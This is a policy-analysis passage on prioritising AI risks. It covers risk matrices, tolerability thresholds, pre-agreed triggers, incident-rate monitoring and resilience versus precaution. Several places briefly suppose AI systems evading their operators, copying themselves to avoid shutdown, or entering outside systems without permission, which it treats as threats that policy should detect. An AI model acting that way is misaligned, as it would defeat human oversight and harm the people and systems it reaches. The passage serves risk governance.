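Headlines may pull policy towards the last incident, even though news about one risk does not make the others less dangerous. The British list from July treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers, whereas the responses that autumn are mostly about keeping control of AI systems. None of the four responses is mainly about stopping someone from using AI to make a biological weapon. Yet the Delphi panel rated weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe AI risks, and more Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about misuse than about autonomous agents.

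The other reading is that the headlines helped governments adopt measures that experts already supported. Loss of control had no entry in the British register and received only a general warning in the American assessment, although many researchers considered it a serious danger. On this view, the autumn's focus on control filled that gap. Outside audits and incident reporting were also well-developed ideas by then, so politicians did not have to invent them in a panic.

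A proposal's age is not enough to support the second reading. A plan may be ready because experts agree on it or because one group is better organised than its opponents, and an event can help either kind of plan. For example, outside evaluation has wide support among AI safety researchers, while a ban on superintelligence divides experts.

Governments can also learn from a disaster without preparing only for a repeat of it. Before 2023, the UK register based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness. After COVID-19, officials chose to plan for an unknown pathogen rather than another coronavirus, and to consider more varied scenarios. Australia has a similar choice. Stronger protection for health portals would mostly guard against a repeat of the Medicare breach. A duty to report serious AI incidents within days, like the one in the EU code, would also help with a stolen model, an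 attack on a power grid or an agent that nobody can shut down.

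## Methods for matching policy attention to risk

A government that sets its AI priorities after an incident will probably give too much weight to whatever the incident involved. If it has compared the threats beforehand, it can check the headlines against that comparison. Saeri and colleagues note that under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, organisations should rank risks by likelihood and impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This is hard to do for AI catastrophes, because nobody can measure their probability and people disagree about how much risk to accept.

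### Separate estimates with ranges

The most basic method is to ask a panel for a separate probability for each threat, using the same severity threshold and deadline. The panel should also publish a range for each estimate and say which threats overlap. The Delphi study did most of this. It also covered who should act, which can't be inferred from a probability. Its experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. If developers bear little of the harm, they have less reason to prevent it. This argument for regulation doesn't depend on an exact probability.

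Ranges matter because a mean can mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, as Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Suppose five specialists put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 4.2%. An official who trusts all five equally should use the mean to calculate expected harm, but should also know that one person's estimate accounts for almost all of it. Finding out why that person is so worried could be more useful than any immediate spending on the threat.

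Errors are easier to find in a table of separate probabilities for each threat than in a single overall figure. With the table, the panel can at least check that its probability for a catastrophe of any kind is no lower than its highest probability for a single threat. Both methods rely on guesses, though, and critics can fairly say that a table makes those guesses look like measurements.

### A worked ranking

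Consider three invented threats:

| Threat | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| B | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 0.01% | 100 million | 10,000 |

A would happen about every three years and would probably get most of the news coverage. C has less than a 1% chance of happening in an 80-year lifetime, but it ranks first in expected deaths.

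C's rank depends on its probability, which nobody can measure. If that probability is a hundred times lower, at one in a million per year, C's expected deaths fall to 100 and it drops below B. Surveys can't reliably tell these two probabilities apart. The college graduates' estimates of extinction changed by far more than a factor of a hundred when the question asked for odds.

An official who can't choose between the two figures for C can average them. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected toll from C is 5,050 deaths a year, well above B's. C stays ahead as long as the official gives the higher figure more than about a 9% chance of being right. Doubt about a grave threat is therefore a weak reason to move it down the list. But this method also lets anyone push a far-fetched threat to the top by assuming a high enough death toll.

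Ranking threats by what action can achieve reduces that problem. Suppose the same budget could cut the risk from A by 50%, from B by 20% or from C by 1%:

| Threat | Expected deaths per year | Reduction the budget buys | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| B | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| C | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

B now ranks first, although C is the larger risk. C would rank first again if the money could reduce it by more than 2%, so part of the budget might be best spent on research into better ways of reducing C.

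Likelihood estimates are especially hard to apply to misuse because attackers respond to defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that methods designed for engineered systems don't account for terrorists who study their options before choosing one. If a government protects the water supply because an attack there seems most likely, the attackers may choose hospitals instead. The government would do better to estimate how much risk remains after attackers have adapted, which favours measures that protect many targets at once. A capable AI system trying to evade its operators might adapt in the same way.

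### Why risk matrices misorder threats

Because exact figures are so uncertain, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of impact on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The bands of the UK's National Risk Register give the three invented threats these scores over five years:

| Threat | Likelihood score | Impact score | Product |
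|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the scores would rank A and B equal and C last, though C has ten times B's expected deaths and more than 300 times A's. The register's top band for impact has no upper limit, which hides the difference between B and C.

Better bands would help, but they can't fully solve the problem. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that matrices can give higher ratings to smaller risks. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why. If impact is on the horizontal axis, probability is on the vertical axis, and risk is their product, then all hazards with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a larger impact needs a smaller probability to give the same product.

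The borders between cells in a risk matrix are horizontal or vertical, so curves of equal risk cross them. If two neighbouring cells have different ratings, the curve through a point on their shared border enters both. A hazard just above the curve in the lower-rated cell is a larger risk than one just below it in the higher-rated cell, so the matrix ranks the two in the wrong order. No choice of ratings can prevent this while the cells are rectangles.

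The errors are worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common, as is broadly true of AI threats. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, everything below 0.5 counts as low, and a hazard's frequency always equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 gets a low rating because it is low on both scales, and its risk is 0.14. One with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 gets a medium rating, but its risk is only 0.065. Every medium-rated hazard in this example has a lower risk than every low-rated one, so choosing at random would be better than using the matrix.

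The problem may be less common in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, placed 12 infections spread by donated blood in a matrix. The risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000, but every infection rated medium was a larger risk than those rated low. The kind of error Cox described appeared only when the team added hypothetical hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

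Cox's rules for consistency create a more worrying problem for AI. In a three-by-three risk matrix with three colours, the rules allow only one pattern. Every cell in the lowest likelihood band is green, so a threat of extinction in that band would get the same colour as a minor nuisance.

Risk matrices are popular partly because they are easy to discuss, but better designs exist. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes one whose cells grow as the risk increases, which the UK used in its 2020 register. Members of the public who used it to compare risks answered 11 of 18 questions correctly, only slightly more than the nine expected from coin tosses. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes basing ratings on probability forecasts so that people can check them against outcomes. That could work for storms, but there are no outcomes to check for AI catastrophes. A simpler improvement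 would be for officials to publish their estimated ranges beside each score.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Ranking threats shows which are worse, but not whether any is acceptable. Regulators in other industries often set a tolerability threshold, which limits how likely a given harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the annual risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

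The LEAP experts' median forecast was a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. For an average person, that implies at least a 0.03% risk of death over about four and a half years, or roughly 0.7 in 10,000 a year. This is just below the British nuclear limit and about 70 times the level considered broadly acceptable. But a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people would die at once. Regulators usually set several limits for deaths, each pairing a number of deaths with a likelihood, and a limit of that kind would suit AI catastrophes better.

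AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require new safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving these thresholds from a limit on risk. Suppose a government decides that no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. Suppose also that experts think ten groups are trying to cause one, and that a new model would raise each group's yearly chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. The model would add about one percentage point, ten times the limit, so doubling a group's chance of success is well past the capability threshold. The company could release the model only with safeguards that stopped at least nine in ten attempts to use it this way.

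A shared limit on risk helps a company set consistent thresholds across threats. Without one, it could set a strict threshold for hacking and a lax one for biological weapons without realising it. But every number in the example is a guess, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to guess low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk estimates to inform those thresholds but not to determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits on risk.

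Practice has moved slowly since then. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to say when severe risks would become intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 8% for defining its risk tolerance, because the framework never stated one explicitly. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI.

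*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many organisations also judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. If that baseline is what is already on the market, small increases can accumulate. Eight releases that each add 10% to the existing risk would more than double it.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, requiring its developers to make a strong case for safety before passing each of a list of thresholds. The proposal follows industries such as nuclear power, where US reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. According to the paper, nobody can yet make a complete case for models far more advanced than those of 2025. A government that adopted the rule would therefore have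 to choose between a long delay and a lower standard of proof.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Once companies see a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the criteria for acceptable risk beforehand makes this harder. By agreeing on a trigger in advance, people specify which evidence will change which policy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes company frameworks in which reaching a capability threshold triggers measures such as a pause in deployment or stronger security.

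A researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests starting with the decision, since p(doom) matters only when it would change one. Suppose a testing rule would cost $2 billion a year and prevent a quarter of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It is worth the cost if the yearly probability of that catastrophe exceeds

$2 billion / (0.25 × $1,000 billion) = 0.8%.

Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the rule, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If the rule cost $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 8%, so their disagreement would matter. Research funding should go mainly to questions whose answers could change a decision in this way.

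A government might agree on triggers like these:

| Evidence | Threat | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Loss of control | No wider release until the developer shows that it can contain the model |
| A model lets non-specialists complete a key step in making a pathogen | Misuse | Identity checks for users and stronger protection against theft of the model |
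| Agents enter outside systems without permission more often than an agreed rate | Loss of control and cyberattacks | Restricted internet access |
| Independent audits find no such break-ins for two years | Loss of control and cyberattacks | Some restrictions end |

The two-year rule exists because a government that tightens its policy after bad news should also be ready to relax it after good news.

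Triggers can fail because the next disaster may not resemble anything on the list. A general rule would partly cover this, for example by requiring an independent review after any serious incident that nobody had planned for. A company or minister may also abandon a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Requiring a public explanation and a delay before any change would make this harder but couldn't prevent it. The case for triggers is based on incentives and practice in other industries, and it would be stronger if someone had tested whether triggers improve decisions about AI.

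### Incident rates and near misses

A trigger based on an incident rate needs usage data as well as incident reports. Suppose companies report 12 unauthorised break-ins by AI agents during 40 million hours of use one year, and 18 during 120 million hours the next. The rate has halved, from 0.30 to 0.15 per million hours, even though the number of break-ins has risen. The lower rate is evidence that the agents have become better behaved, provided that companies report as fully as before.

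If usage data show that a system has completed *n* independent uses without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To demonstrate aviation's standard of one failure per billion hours this way, a company would need to run a system for about three billion hours without a failure. Testing alone therefore can't show that a new model is that safe.

Near misses, in which some safeguards fail but others prevent serious harm, are far more common than disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 1% chance. If the failures are independent, a million dangerous situations would produce about one catastrophe and 300 cases in which exactly two safeguards fail. If regulators instead count 3,000 such cases, the safeguards are failing more often than expected or tending to fail together. Either way, a catastrophe is more likely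 than originally estimated, and regulators can learn this before one happens.

Companies have reasons not to report incidents, since a report can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Aviation regulators encourage reports of near misses by protecting the people who make them, and AI regulators could offer similar protection while fining companies that conceal serious incidents. AI regulators should expect the recorded rate to rise at first as reporting improves. A harder problem is that AI models change quickly, so last year's rate may be a poor guide to next year's systems. *Bounding the Black Box* adds that in some new uses, such as emergency response, AI has no accident record from which to set an acceptable rate.

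### Precaution and resilience

All these methods rely on estimates, even if only to choose a threshold. The case for precaution is that good evidence of an irreversible disaster may arrive too late to prevent it. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic energy in the same year that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The essay recommends wide error margins and building the capacity to adapt. On this view, an official facing estimates from 0.1% to 20% should prepare for the upper end, because extinction is permanent, while a government can repeal a rule that proves unnecessary.

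Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that every choice carries risks, and that the precautionary principle often seems to give clear advice only because availability makes one danger stand out. A pause on AI, for example, might delay a medical treatment or let a less careful developer take the lead. This objection defeats a rule of avoiding all risk, but not a preference for choices that a government can later reverse. That preference would also count against permanent emergency powers over AI, which might be as hard to undo as a reckless release.

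The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject policy based on probabilities of extinction and prefer resilience. They accept on their site, AI as Normal Technology, that evidence of existential risk may come too late. Their paper of the same name, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes making it a major goal of policy to reduce uncertainty and strengthening society's ability to absorb shocks. They recommend general social resilience, better technical and institutional foundations for defence, measures that help however AI develops, and others suited to a future in which AI remains an ordinary technology. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse in such a future.

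A reader of their earlier site, AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate existential risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it either. The resilience approach also depends on a forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. If they came within a few years, many of the defences might not be ready.

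How much a government should rely on resilience depends mainly on whether society would survive the first disaster and be able to learn from it. Society very probably would in the case of cyberattacks, so backups and faster repairs are a good investment at almost any estimate of the risk. Public health measures would help against a pandemic whether or not AI had helped to cause it. Resilience protects much less against loss of control if the system that caused the damage also obstructs the recovery. A government can therefore accept most of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme and still want limits on the most capable models.

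People with opposing forecasts already agree on some policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written with people behind a scenario of very rapid progress, reports substantial agreement on near-term priorities. They agreed partly because both sides expected AI to remain mostly a tool for some years, so the agreement may weaken as systems become more capable. Resilience can also appeal to governments concerned with competition, and *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that it should be central to national AI strategy.

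### Campaigning on concrete harms

Even a well-designed policy needs political support. When the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests largely decide the outcome, which Trippenbach and colleagues expect to favour the technology industry. They recommend campaigning on relatable harms, such as lost jobs and danger to children, to win support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk.

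A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs scored highest and children also did well, with little variation between the three messages. Existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

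The test measured which messages people prefer, but not whether those messages make them act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job prospects with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording may also have mattered a lot. For example, one badly received message lowered the average for mental health. Unprompted mentions of AI as a likely cause of extinction rose in 2026, after the test, so the subject may now be easier to raise.

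Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about harms such as suicides linked to chatbots to lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use the same powers against larger threats. They admit that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. Congress designed oil-spill law around tankers, and the law later fitted a drilling disaster badly, which suggests that the risk is real. An audit of how a chatbot talks to teenagers would do little to show whether anyone could shut down an AI agent that resisted.

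The strategy also risks misleading people. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that availability can make people think such deaths are more common than they are, but still recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A true story about a child's death can be a good reason for a law. But if campaigners expect listeners to overestimate how often such deaths occur, and don't correct them, they are relying on a mistake. They also mislead people if they hide that their main aim is to prevent extinction.

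Campaigners could avoid both problems by giving the best available figures and stating both reasons for the policy. For example, a leaflet might say that independent testing would protect children now and could help prevent a catastrophe later. Researchers could test whether mentioning the second reason reduces support. If it does, a campaign that left it out would have won support for child protection but not for a policy on catastrophic risk, and that support might disappear when the rules became expensive. Stating both reasons would also leave opponents no hidden aim to expose.

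### Slowing alarm without silencing the public

Kuran and Sunstein worried that an alarm could spread so fast that governments would act before anyone checked it. They cited estimates that some US safety rules cost about $100,000 for each life saved and others more than $10 million, and thought such cascades of alarm explained part of the difference. One estimate suggested the government could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money.

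Kuran and Sunstein proposed remedies that would make officials compare risks before acting. A congressional committee would rank dangers and publicise poor uses of money. Outside scientists would review the evidence behind new rules, and agencies would weigh costs against benefits. A stronger White House office would set priorities across agencies, including for serious risks that the public was ignoring. Courts could reject rules likely to do more harm than good. A public website would list the probability of each risk, or a range, along with both sides of any scientific dispute and the results of anonymous opinion surveys.

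A website of this kind for AI could correct several errors in the September 2026 coverage by listing the outcome, deadline and source of each estimate. It would have to show wide disagreement, since no body of scientists could supply a settled probability. Cost-benefit analysis would be harder, because an agency would reject almost any precaution if it set the probability of extinction at zero for lack of data, and accept almost any cost if it used 10%. The agency would need to test its conclusions across the whole range of estimates.

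Another of their proposals would work badly for AI. They cautiously favoured laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products, while admitting that such laws might deter warnings about real hazards. AI developers' employees have some of the best information about the dangers, and a similar law for AI could discourage them from speaking. Even a law that covered only deliberate lies could have this effect, because defending a lawsuit is expensive.

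The democratic objection applies to any attempt to protect experts from public pressure. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) reviews Sunstein's later case for giving independent experts more authority. It argues that people's fears often express their values and their picture of a good society, and that experts disagree partly for the same reason. Experts using cost-benefit analysis could therefore override the public's values while claiming only to correct its factual errors. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006), a reply to Sunstein, argues that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing public perceptions as failures of reasoning.

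Kuran and Sunstein had already accepted part of this. They wanted the public's considered values to count even when the resulting policy saved fewer lives, but thought officials should check factual claims first. Values and facts are hard to separate for AI, because even the choice of severity threshold reflects values. Expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether a permanent dictatorship that kills few people counts as a catastrophe.

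Elected governments could decide, after consulting the public, which harms count and how much risk is tolerable. Specialists would then estimate the probabilities and publish their disagreements. If most people want stricter limits on autonomous AI than on an equally deadly misuse threat because they object more to losing control, a government can reasonably set them.
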